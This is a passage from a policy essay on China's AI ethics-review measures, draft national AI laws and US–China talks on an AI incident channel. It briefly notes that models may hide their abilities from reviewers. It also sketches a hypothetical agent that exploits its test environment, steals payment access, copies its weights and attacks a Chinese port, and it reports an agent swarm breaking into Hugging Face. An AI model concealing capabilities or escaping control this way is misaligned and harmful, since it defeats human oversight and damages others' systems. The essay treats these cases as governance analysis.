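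Under these measures, most AI projects need approval only from the developer's own committee or from a service centre the developer has commissioned. Geopolitechs compares the continuing checks to the regulation of medicines, but a medicines regulator itself decides whether a trial may begin. The centres might be more independent than the committees because they answer to the authorities, though those authorities often also want to attract AI companies, and MIIT's main job is to develop industry.

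### Skills and priorities

MIIT acknowledges in its explanation that companies lack the technical means, adequate standards and tools to govern AI ethics. Ethics committees have similar trouble even in medicine, where they have much more experience than they do with frontier models. In 张's *AI与伦理* (2026), Liu Junrong, an ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, says that the quality of these committees varies widely and that those without the right specialist should at least bring in an independent adviser.

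A model that hides its abilities could mislead even an excellent committee. But the committee can still ask whether the developer has tested the model for self-replication or help with weapons, and refuse the project if the developer hasn't. The measures do not require the committee to ask, and they set no red line that would oblige it to refuse.

Supporters see the measures as an early stage. Wei Yiming, an industry expert quoted by the journalist Yao Yian in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (2026), calls them an "important extension, refinement and improvement" of China's existing system of science ethics. One chapter of the measures covers support for organisations through training, risk warnings and shared tools. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute plan supporting standards on risk assessment, review procedures and the skills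 reviewers need. If these standards include tests for dangerous capabilities, they could fill much of the gap without changing the measures.

On paper, politics matters less in ethics review than in the filing of chatbots. CSET's introduction to the draft describes the committees' task as confirming that AI does not endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". Neither the draft nor the final text mentions the Party, and none of the six criteria concerns political content, though a committee could consider it under "public order". The list for expert review is stronger evidence of political priorities, because it includes programs that can steer public opinion but omits models that can help design a biological weapon, unless they fit another category on the list.

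Officials have also shown more interest in everyday harms. MIIT's explanation gives algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes as examples of growing risks, and Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) mentions discrimination and emotional dependence. This emphasis is reasonable because these problems already affect many people, but a committee trained mainly to find them may not recognise the early signs of a loss of control.

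### The first months of operation

MIIT tested the system in selected cities from 1 June to 30 November 2026. Each province that hosts a national AI pilot zone nominated one or two cities. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026) lists the goals, including more than five standards, a database of risk cases and at least three expert reviews organised by the provincial authorities. The cities then report to MIIT, which promises successful regions publicity, funding and favourable policies, giving them a reason to carry out reviews, though not necessarily to refuse projects.

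Three expert reviews in six months would be very few for a province with many AI companies. They could still be useful if the panels examined difficult cases, because MIIT wants to use what they learn to update the list. On 26 August its vice minister Xin Guobin confirmed that several cities were carrying out ethics reviews. In the remarks reported by the newspaper 成都商报, he did not say how many projects committees had reviewed, changed or stopped. Without these figures it is impossible to tell whether the committees restrain developers or approve nearly everything. Xin also said that MIIT would monitor AI safety risks, share information about them and support research on aligning AI with human values, which could eventually give reviewers better tools.

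Some companies have set up AI ethics committees. Soul App, a Chinese social network, announced one in June, according to 澎湃新闻's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026). The article presents it as a response to AI's growing role in keeping users company and influencing their decisions. These concerns are sensible for a social network, but they are little evidence of how a developer of frontier models would treat a dangerous project.

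The most detailed guidance so far covers AI that reads medical scans. In August a subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission published ethical guidelines for research on this technology. *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步* (刘, 2026) explains that developers should show that an algorithm detects disease accurately enough and gets similar results across machines, hospitals and patient groups. A committee can check such results numerically. Nothing comparable exists for general-purpose agents, whose users may give them tasks that no one anticipated.

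MIIT and the Ministry of Science and Technology may change the list at any time without a new law. They could make the measures much more relevant to catastrophic risk by adding training runs above a certain amount of computing power, or agents that can copy themselves, and sending those projects to experts the developer did not choose. They could also revise the measures to restore the duty to assess misuse. Only a higher-ranking text could create new penalties for companies that ignore the experts, which is one reason some Chinese scholars want a national AI law.

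## The campaign for a national AI law

In its 2017 AI development plan, China's government called for a first framework of AI laws, ethical norms and policies by 2025. Supporters of a general AI law want a statute that ranks above the ministries' separate rules and sets basic duties for every developer. As of early December 2026, China had no such statute and the government had not published a draft, although officials had promised all year to speed up the work.

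### In and out of the legislative plans

The State Council drafts many of China's laws and submits them to the NPC Standing Committee, which often debates a bill three times before voting. Each year both bodies publish a plan of the laws they expect to work on. According to DigiChina, the State Council announced in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, that it would work towards an AI law. The law appeared among the bills in preparation that year and again in 2024. In *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), the law firm Akin Gump took the 2024 entry to mean that legislators would receive a draft within the year. But bills in preparation have no deadline, and legislators did not receive one.

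In 2025 the entry was replaced by a promise to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI", according to Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025). The NPC Standing Committee's own plan told government departments to research and draft such legislation promptly, but left open when it would be debated. Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, denied that interest had faded. Zhang pointed out that amendments to the Company Law had also dropped out of annual plans before legislators passed them, and that the new wording left room for narrower laws alongside a general one. The wording would also allow legislators to pass narrower laws without a general one.

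| Year | AI law listed by name? | What the State Council's plan promised |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Yes, among bills in preparation | A draft AI law for the NPC Standing Committee |
| 2024 | Yes, among bills in preparation | The same |
| 2025 | No | Legislation for the "sound development" of AI |
| 2026 | No | Faster "comprehensive legislation" on AI, plus rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses |

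The 2026 plan is ambiguous too. Its preface promises comprehensive AI legislation, but its lists of bills do not include an AI law. The lists contain 14 bills to submit that year and 28 more in preparation, including laws on pharmacists, blood donation and aerospace, according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). An open category for urgent projects could still include an AI bill.

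Officials have sounded keener on a national AI law than the lists suggest. Justice Minister He Rong pledged in March 2026 to accelerate research and legislation on AI. In August Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, The Straits Times reported. Research comes well before a bill, so his statement committed China to little. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the remarks and noted that China still had no unified national AI statute.

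Three days later the NPC Standing Committee ended its session by passing laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and activities in Antarctica. It also ratified the agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), which mentions no AI law. In *PRC National People’s Congress Gathers Inputs for 2027 AI Law Draft* (2026), the translator David Cowhig expects legislators to discuss one in 2027 but cites no official timetable. Wang's statement makes a law look somewhat more likely than it did in the spring, though a "basic" law could be a short framework with few duties for developers.

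### The Model Law and its negative list

Scholars have meanwhile drafted their own AI laws. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state institution, published a Model AI Law in August 2023 and has revised it since. The European Chinese Law Research Hub's *The making of an Artificial Intelligence Law* explains that such drafts are often a first step towards legislation, though legislators vary in how far they rely on them. This group is well connected, as the experts who wrote version 2.0 included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024).

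Version 1.0, which DigiChina published in translation (2023), relies on a "negative list" of risky AI products and services. A company would need a government permit before it researched, developed or provided anything on the list. To get one, it would have to show that it had staff qualified in human supervision, technical measures to keep the system controllable, and an emergency plan suited to the risks. Officials would have 10 working days to check the paperwork and 45 days to decide, with a possible 10-day extension. The company would have to reapply if technical improvements changed the risks.

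Under the Model Law, anything not on the government's list would only need a filing, which the provider could submit up to 10 working days after launch. For most chatbots this would be looser than current practice, in which the company waits for the CAC to accept its model before opening it to the public. The strictest control would move from public chatbots to whatever the government put on the list.

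Developers of foundation models, the large general models that others build on, would have extra duties to manage risks to national security and the public, publish a yearly social responsibility report, and set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise the model's development. The outside majority would improve on the ethics committees, where a company's own staff can outvote the outsiders. But the draft does not specify who would choose the outsiders or whether they could stop a project.

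Serious violations could cost a company up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 4 percent of its previous year's revenue. A developer or provider that neglected its duties would have to compensate anyone its AI system harmed, unless it could prove it was not at fault.

### Zhang Linghan's "critical AI"

Zhang and six colleagues, one of them an engineer at CAICT, circulated another proposal in March 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2024). It would not introduce a new licence, so developers would need one only where another law or a State Council regulation required it. The strictest duties would apply to "critical AI", which includes AI in critical infrastructure, AI that significantly affects people's lives, freedom or dignity, and the largest foundation models.

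Developers and providers of critical AI would have to appoint a person responsible for safety, prepare for emergencies, assess risks at least once a year and report to the authorities. Providers would also have to register with the government within seven working days of learning that their system counted as critical. Officials could carry out random tests, commission outside audits and run emergency drills. For any AI, critical or not, they could inspect premises where they suspected violations and, with approval, seize equipment.

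| | Model Law 1.0 | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Permit before research or release if the AI is on the negative list; filing for other services | Licence only if another law or regulation requires it; registration for critical AI |
| Powerful models | Risk management, mostly external supervisory body, yearly public report | Yearly risk assessment, safety officer, emergency plan, official tests |
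| Liability | Compensation if a company neglected its duties and cannot prove it was not at fault | Developers, providers or users liable in specified cases of misuse; relief possible for companies in regulatory pilots |
| Open source | Support for open-source communities; the permit rules make no exception for them | Support for publishing source code; agreements would help allocate responsibility |

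Both drafts promote open source, and version 2.0 of the Model Law added more detail on it, according to Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024). For a dangerous model, the rules that apply before release matter most. Version 1.0 would have required a developer to get a permit before publishing the weights of a model on the negative list. An agreement between developer and users, as Zhang proposes, could settle who pays for ordinary damage but could not undo the release.

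### Which articles would reach loss of control

Several articles of the Model Law would apply if people lost control of an AI system. Article 4 states as a principle that people must be able to supervise and control AI continuously. Article 50 more concretely requires that humans be able to intervene and take over at any time while a system on the negative list is operating. But it applies to providers, so it might not cover a model still in its developer's laboratory. Article 24, the permit requirement, would cover that model, and Article 54 would let officials order a developer to suspend work that the officials considered harmful.

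The outcome then depends on which systems officials list. Under Article 23, they are to consider how important a system is and how much harm would follow if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed or illegally obtained it. Because these are all things that outsiders do to a system, a model that might copy itself to other computers on its own fits the criteria poorly, and officials would have to interpret them broadly to list it.

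Article 9 of Zhang's proposal requires developers to set up human supervision, and Article 56 lets developers of critical AI interrupt a system in an emergency. Article 62 is probably the most useful for addressing loss of control because it has officials test critical systems themselves. But under Article 50, a foundation model is critical once it reaches a certain level of computing power, parameters and "scale of use". If a model has to meet all three conditions, a very capable one that only its developer's engineers use might not count as critical.

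The two drafts would treat the imaginary Hangzhou company, with its autonomous agent for in-house use, differently. If the negative list covered such agents, the company would need a permit before training, and the government could suspend or revoke the permit after a major incident. If the list did not cover them, the company would not have to file the agent, because the filing duty applies to providers. Under Zhang's proposal, the company could start without new permission, but inspectors could test the agent later if the government classed it as critical.

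Zhejiang University released a newer draft, version 2.0 of its proposed AI law, on 7 November 2026, and Cowhig translated a Chinese news report on it. The draft deals with agents directly. It would require that users be able to set an agent's task, powers and time limit, and to suspend or withdraw its authority. The agent could not widen its powers by reinterpreting the task or by calling on other tools. Li Wenlong, one of the drafters, gave the example that an agent asked to compare the prices of two restaurants may not then order or pay for a meal. The drafters seem to have had consumer disputes in mind, but many researchers also expect a loss of control to begin with an agent expanding its powers without authorisation. The rule would help most if it led developers to build technical limits that an agent could not get around.

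### The case for waiting

Xue Lan's "agile governance" offers a reason not to put everything into one statute, although Xue was explaining China's practice to Senator Sanders and did not argue against a law. In the I-AIIG transcript, Xue says that governments have to give up trying to be accurate and comprehensive all the time, and should act quickly, accept that a rule will have gaps, and update it later. Xue also says that officials and companies should stop playing cat and mouse and work on the risks together.

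Uncertainty about the technology strengthens this argument. If lawmakers had written a statute around chatbots in 2023, they would already have needed to revise it for agents. A fixed limit on computing power would also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. Ministries can revise their own rules much faster than the legislature can amend a law.

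China's current Five-Year Plan endorses a related idea called "trigger-based regulation", which a contributor to DigiChina's forum on the plan describes as letting innovation go ahead and stepping in quickly when concrete risks emerge. This works well for harms that start small but is much riskier for a catastrophe, because the first concrete sign of danger could be the disaster itself. A near miss, such as a model breaking out of a test environment, would be a safer trigger, but only if regulators hear about it.

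There is also a fear that a national law would slow industry. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), published by AI Safety in China, reports that the plan calls for exploring paths to artificial general intelligence and that the government's 2026 work report urges faster adoption of AI agents. The plan's only examples of AI risks are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. Competition with the United States also discourages a comprehensive law. Geopolitechs reports that some American companies have cited China's lack of one as a reason for caution about strict rules in the United States. Its author would be "genuinely surprised" if China adopted a framework resembling the European Union's AI Act.

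Opponents of a new law can also point out that regulators already punish companies without one. In June 2025 the Shanghai branch of the CAC announced penalties against generative AI services that had ignored its orders. Inspectors found that three companies had put services back online without approval or adequate safeguards. Geopolitechs describes this as the first publicly disclosed case of its kind. The violations involved cloned voices, fake images of public figures and pornography. The case shows that the rules for public services work at least some of the time, but it is weak evidence that regulators could deal with a dangerous model inside a laboratory.

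### What supporters of a law reply

Zhang argues that only a unified law can consistently answer basic questions that narrow rules leave open, such as the legal status of AI, who should govern it and who is liable for harm. Quan Heng, a Shanghai delegate to the National People's Congress, and several colleagues proposed a law in 2025 for a similar reason. They wrote that existing national laws deal with single elements of AI, such as data, while local regulations rank too low to handle systems that operate across regions. They wanted four classes of AI, from prohibited practices to low-risk systems, much like the European approach, which Geopolitechs considers China unlikely to adopt.

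A stronger argument for a national law is that ministries lack certain powers. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, a ministry cannot create a new licence by issuing a rule. A national permit for training dangerous models would need a law, or at least a decision or regulation from the State Council. Under the Civil Code, courts can presume that a defendant was at fault only if a law provides for that presumption. Without such a law, a person harmed by AI would normally have to show what the developer did wrong, which is difficult when the company holds the evidence.

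These powers are compatible with agile governance. A law could require a permit for models above a danger threshold and let regulators revise the threshold every year. Both scholars' drafts already work roughly this way, since officials would update the negative list or the grading of AI systems. Xue also makes an exception to light punishment where there is clear danger to the public. The disagreement is therefore over how much evidence of danger the government should need before it restricts a developer. Anyone who thinks the first serious loss of control could be irreversible has good reason to want a permit requirement now, while those who expect clear warnings can wait for them.

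### What legislators, regulators and judges have done instead

The NPC Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article puts AI safety into a national law but gives developers no new duty to test or report. The amendment also raised the maximum fine for the worst cybersecurity failures to 10 million yuan. This fine could apply if a company's neglect let a runaway model damage an important network, but only after the damage had occurred. AI Safety in China predicted in March that more laws would gain AI provisions through similar amendments.

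The 2026 rules on AI companions are a good example of acting early on a narrow problem. According to a definition quoted by the legal publisher Chambers, they cover services that imitate human thinking and communication and interact emotionally with the public in mainland China. Regulators published a draft in December 2025 and had final rules by April 2026, including a ban on AI partners for minors. A national law would have taken far longer. But the rules apply to a service because of its emotional relationship with users, so they don't cover a far more capable model that does research inside a company.

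Without an AI law, judges have had to decide questions of liability, and the Supreme People's Court has issued an opinion to guide them. Such guidance can make rulings in similar cases more consistent and help companies estimate what carelessness might cost them, but it cannot create a permit requirement or authorise laboratory inspections. Liability is also a weak deterrent to catastrophe, because no company could pay for harm on that scale. A developer that would go bankrupt after a smaller disaster has little additional financial reason to prevent a larger one.

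Other national rules on AI are being drafted. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported in August that a bill to revise the Road Traffic Safety Law has a chapter on autonomous vehicles. In November the National Data Administration published 12 draft measures on data for AI, which Xinhua reports would clarify how developers may use data for training and who is responsible when data is transferred. The magazine Outlook, in *AI立法地方探路* (2026), describes local governments' AI legislation as scouting the way for future safety rules. National legislators could learn from these local experiments, but a city would struggle to regulate a frontier developer that can train its models elsewhere.

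### What frontier developers still need not do

In late 2026 a Chinese company could still train a frontier model without government permission, unless its ethics committee put the project on the list for expert review. No rule sets a level of computing power or capability that automatically triggers government review. The filing and ethics rules still do not require developers to test for the most extreme dangers, report a model that evades its controls, or prove a model safe before publishing its weights.

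A short law could close most of these gaps without settling every question about AI. It could make tests and incident reports compulsory, require developers to notify a regulator before very large training runs, and let the regulator stop a project. Reports of near misses could also help regulators decide when trigger-based rules should take effect.

The scholars disagree on who should hold these powers. The Model Law would create a National AI Office, while Zhang's proposal would leave supervision to existing departments under a coordinating body. A single office would be easier to hold responsible if a dangerous model escaped. But the Model Law would put its office in charge of AI development as well as regulation, so the officials deciding whether to stop a project would also have a reason to want it to succeed.

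## US–China government talks and the AI incident channel

Even a strict Chinese AI law would bind only developers within China's legal reach. If an American company lost control of a model, the model could enter Chinese networks within minutes, and a Chinese model could do the same in the United States. The two governments have held official talks on AI risks since May 2024. By early December 2026, they had agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. American officials also reported a promise to keep humans involved in major military operations. None of these steps is a treaty or requires companies in either country to do anything.

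### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese one. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations to take the lead in global governance. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office in January 2025.

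Biden and Xi themselves achieved more when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, where they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, and American officials had been urging China to follow. The American and Chinese governments both included the Lima commitment in their accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny it.

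However, the commitment covers only the decision to launch, not the AI systems that might watch for incoming missiles or advise commanders. A president with ten minutes to respond to a false alarm from such a system would formally be in control but have little chance of discovering the mistake. The two governments also did not agree on a way to check each other's nuclear command systems.

### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

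AI was on the agenda again when Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two leaders discussed an official dialogue on AI but did not formally set one up. They also signed nothing on guardrails, as Stan (2026) points out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Reuters later reported that distillation came up in talks in July, and that Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique.

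The next talks were in New York on 20 September, a few days before Xi's state visit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met He Lifeng, the vice-premier in charge of China's economy, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Sedensky (2026) reports in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that he wanted more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

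*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the September talks as the two countries' first AI dialogue, though the Geneva meeting came more than two years earlier. The main change was that trade officials led the September talks, held in New York on the sidelines of tariff negotiations, whereas security officials and diplomats had met in Geneva. Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents, which probably helped them reach an agreement quickly, but neither runs an agency that would detect an escaped AI system or know how to stop it.

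Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the morning of the main meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi seemed to disagree, saying in his opening remarks that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control at all times. Even so, by the end of the visit they had agreed on the dialogue and the incident channel.

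### Two accounts of the September agreement

The White House published its list of results late on Friday, and the Chinese government published its own on Saturday. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) sets out the American version. The Chinese version below comes from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and an Associated Press report on ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

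| | White House | Chinese government and state media |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" or "SI", which both sides had agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence", with no mention of a new name |
| Dialogue | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | A dialogue on AI, also on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |
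| Armed forces | Faster work on crisis communications | A memorandum on crisis communications and preventing crises |

The two accounts agree on substance and differ mostly in terminology. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and Xi has apparently not adopted the term. In its report on the leaders' next meeting, in November, Xinhua used "artificial intelligence" in summarising Xi's remarks and "super intelligence" in summarising Trump's.

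The difference would matter if the two governments ever wrote detailed rules for the channel. As most researchers use the term "SI", an "SI incident" would involve only a system far more capable than an ordinary agent, so it would exclude such an agent breaking into a foreign network, while "AI-related incidents" could include a criminal using a chatbot to write a fraudulent email. Officials would need a much better definition than either to decide whether to send a warning.

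Neither government explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what information a warning should contain. The American press compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Beijing seems to value the talks partly because they could help AI development, and it has objected to safety measures that would keep it from catching up with the United States.

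### Bessent's plans and the Shenzhen summit

Bessent described the American plans most fully on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgement. He said the dialogue should prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems, and that nobody should have illusions about their differences.

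This is close to the "safe zones" that Xue Lan proposed to Senator Sanders in April. But exchanging best practices does not oblige anyone to use them. China could explain how it tests chatbots for political content, and the United States could explain how it tests models for hacking ability, without either country changing what a developer must do before releasing a model.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. News reports that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI originated with Trump, who used the phrase in an NBC interview that day. He also said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The official Chinese account, published by Xiong (2026) in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, does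 not mention guardrails. It says Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks, and Trump named super intelligence as an area for cooperation, along with farm products and energy. The evidence shows that both presidents were willing to keep talking about safety, but not that they agreed on a particular safeguard.

It is unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described it as still to come. Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor a Reuters report on Bessent's interview the next day mentions a separate session. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the session, since Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue.

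### Humans in military decisions

In that interview, with CNBC on 20 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. He considered this one of the trip's main achievements. He added that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

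This promise covers much more than the Lima commitment, which was only about nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker. Both governments published the Lima commitment, while the evidence for the Shenzhen promise is what an American official said on television. According to the Chinese account, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's version but does not mention armed forces. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the promise would work.

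Bessent's own description is also ambiguous. He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" actions and operations. A drone that picks out and destroys a single truck might break the promise on the first reading but not on the second. Ships already use automatic guns against incoming missiles because a human would often be too slow, and neither navy is likely to give them up. "Involved" is also a weak standard. An officer who approves a hundred targets in two minutes is involved in the decision, even if a computer has effectively made it.

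A more useful agreement would list the decisions that a human must make, specify how much time and information that person needs, and require records of who decided. Each country could adopt such rules for its own forces without waiting for a treaty. Checking whether the other side's forces follow them would be far harder, because the software that separates a supervised weapon from an autonomous one is secret and easy to change.

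### What the Cold War and Chernobyl can teach

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when delivering and decoding a message between the two leaders could take many hours. Although popularly called the red telephone, it was a pair of teleprinters that staff watched day and night and tested every hour. Because the messages were written, each side had time to translate them accurately and think before replying.

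The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, American aircraft took off to help it. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet leaders why the planes were in the air, so that Moscow would not mistake the flights for an attack. An AI channel would have much the same purpose of explaining an event that could look hostile.

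But a hotline does not oblige either government to use it. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. In 1987 they set up centres that exchange notifications in standard formats.

The United States and China have had less success. They agreed on a hotline between their leaders in 1998, but Lim and Kok recall that when American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade the following year, American officials could not get through to their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The equipment worked in both cases, but Chinese leaders either wanted to decide on their position before talking or wanted to show their anger.

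The best model for an incident channel may be the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Governments negotiated it within months of the Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet Union acknowledged only after a Swedish power station detected the radiation. China and the United States have both joined the convention, so they have already accepted this kind of duty for another technology. The last column of the table lists possible AI versions of the convention's main rules.

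| What a channel needs | The 1986 convention | A possible rule for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold | A release of radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another country's safety | An AI system outside its operator's control that has entered, or may enter, the other country's networks |
| Named contacts | An office that other countries know about and can reach at any time | A technical office in each country, whose duty officer can reply without asking a minister |
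| A message format | The time, place, nature and cause of the accident, its likely course and the protective measures | The time of the escape, the system's abilities and known locations, and ways to recognise and block it |
| A duty to answer | Prompt replies to affected countries' questions, as far as practicable | Confirmation within an hour, then updates until both sides close the case |
| Protection of secrets | The sender may provide information in confidence | No model weights or training methods, and a ban on using the details for attacks or rival products |

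The convention has weaknesses that an AI agreement would share. The country where an accident happens decides whether it is serious enough to report, and faces no penalty for not reporting it. Reporting nuclear weapons accidents is also voluntary, and governments would probably insist on the same rule for AI systems that their armed forces lose control of.

An escaped AI agent might leave few signs of where it came from, whereas neighbouring countries can measure radiation and often trace it to its source. The agent's home government could hope that nobody would ever find out, which makes silence more tempting. A warning is also more valuable when the source is hard to trace, because a country that can't identify an attacker may blame the wrong one.

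### How a warning could work

Suppose an American company is testing an agent that searches for security weaknesses, and the agent uses a flaw in its test environment to reach the internet. It rents servers in Singapore with a stolen payment account, then uses them to break into the computers of a port in Ningbo to get more computing power. The break-in stops the port's cranes. Chinese engineers see a skilful intrusion by American software, and their government has to decide whether the United States ordered it.

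A similar incident has already happened within one country's industry. In July, a swarm of OpenAI agents, about 700 of them according to Lim and Kok, broke into Hugging Face. Whether the American government should have warned China would depend on the threshold. If only incidents inside the other country's networks count, it probably did not have to. But Chinese developers publish many of their models on Hugging Face, so they had good reason to want to know quickly.

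In the Ningbo case, the company first has to notice that the agent has gone, then find out whether it still depends on a model running on the company's own servers. If it does, the company can stop the agent by switching off the model, and the warning mainly helps the port clean up its systems. If the agent has copied the model's weights to the rented servers, the company cannot stop it alone and needs help from Singapore and China.

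The company must also tell its government before the government can pass on a warning, and this may be the slowest step. A California law passed in 2025 gives large developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. China's AI rules contain no such duty. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the private sector was a key missing element of the plan. OpenAI seems to see the need too, since it called in September for secure channels for infrastructure operators and governments to share information about threats.

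Once the American office knows, it sends its Chinese counterpart a written message with the time of the escape, the addresses of the rented servers, the agent's likely aims, the traces it leaves on a computer, and what the company does not yet know. The office also states that no American agency directed the agent, but Chinese officials have little reason to believe this claim alone, because a government that had ordered the attack would write the same thing.

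A warning is generally more convincing if it includes technical details that would spoil the sender's own attack. Suppose, using invented percentages, that Chinese officials initially think an attack and an accident are equally likely. They expect an innocent government to send a warning 90 percent of the time and a guilty one to send a bare denial 60 percent of the time, as cover. After a bare denial, they should still put the chance of an attack at 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.9), or 40 percent. A guilty government would be much less likely to send a message containing everything China needs to shut the agent out. If it would do so 5 percent of the time, the chance of an attack after such a message falls to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.9), or about 5 percent.

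The Chinese office should confirm receipt within the hour and report what it sees in Ningbo, whether or not it accepts the American explanation. Both offices would then send updates until they were satisfied that no working copy remained.

The need to protect secrets would cause problems even if both sides acted in good faith. A copy of the agent on a Chinese server might include the weights of one of America's most valuable models. The model's developer would want China to delete the copy immediately, while Chinese investigators would want to keep it as evidence and find out how it got in. The two sides could agree that China would keep only the activity logs, but the Americans would have no sure way to confirm that China had destroyed the rest. American officials might prefer not to send the warning if they expected the copy to end up in a Chinese laboratory.

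The plan is also less suited to open-weight models. EconoTimes reports that Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. If a criminal in a third country runs a downloaded Chinese model and loses control of it, the Chinese government may not know. It would make more sense to require whichever government learns of the incident first to warn the other, wherever the model came from.

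### Trump's rejection of shared rules

Trump repeatedly spoke against joint limits on AI while his officials were negotiating with China. Four days after the Washington summit, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because doing so would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told the other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. He spoke to NBC about minimum guardrails the same day.

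These statements are partly compatible. Neither a warning channel nor an exchange of test methods would slow or block the development of more powerful models, so a president who wants to win the race can still support both. Trump seems to object to rules that would hold American companies back, and nothing agreed so far would do that.

The next steps would be difficult. The channel would work only if companies reported incidents quickly and someone could punish those that didn't. For pre-release tests to prevent a catastrophe, a government would need the power to stop a release. Both requirements are forms of regulation, and Bessent's officials may not know how much regulation Trump would tolerate. Chinese negotiators have the same problem, because they can't tell whether Trump would soon go back on an American promise.

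China has been more consistent but has committed to little more. Xi calls for human control of AI at almost every opportunity but has not said what Chinese developers would have to give up. Chinese officials also point to American chip controls as proof that Washington wants to hold China back, and the United States tightened those controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

### Do the talks matter?

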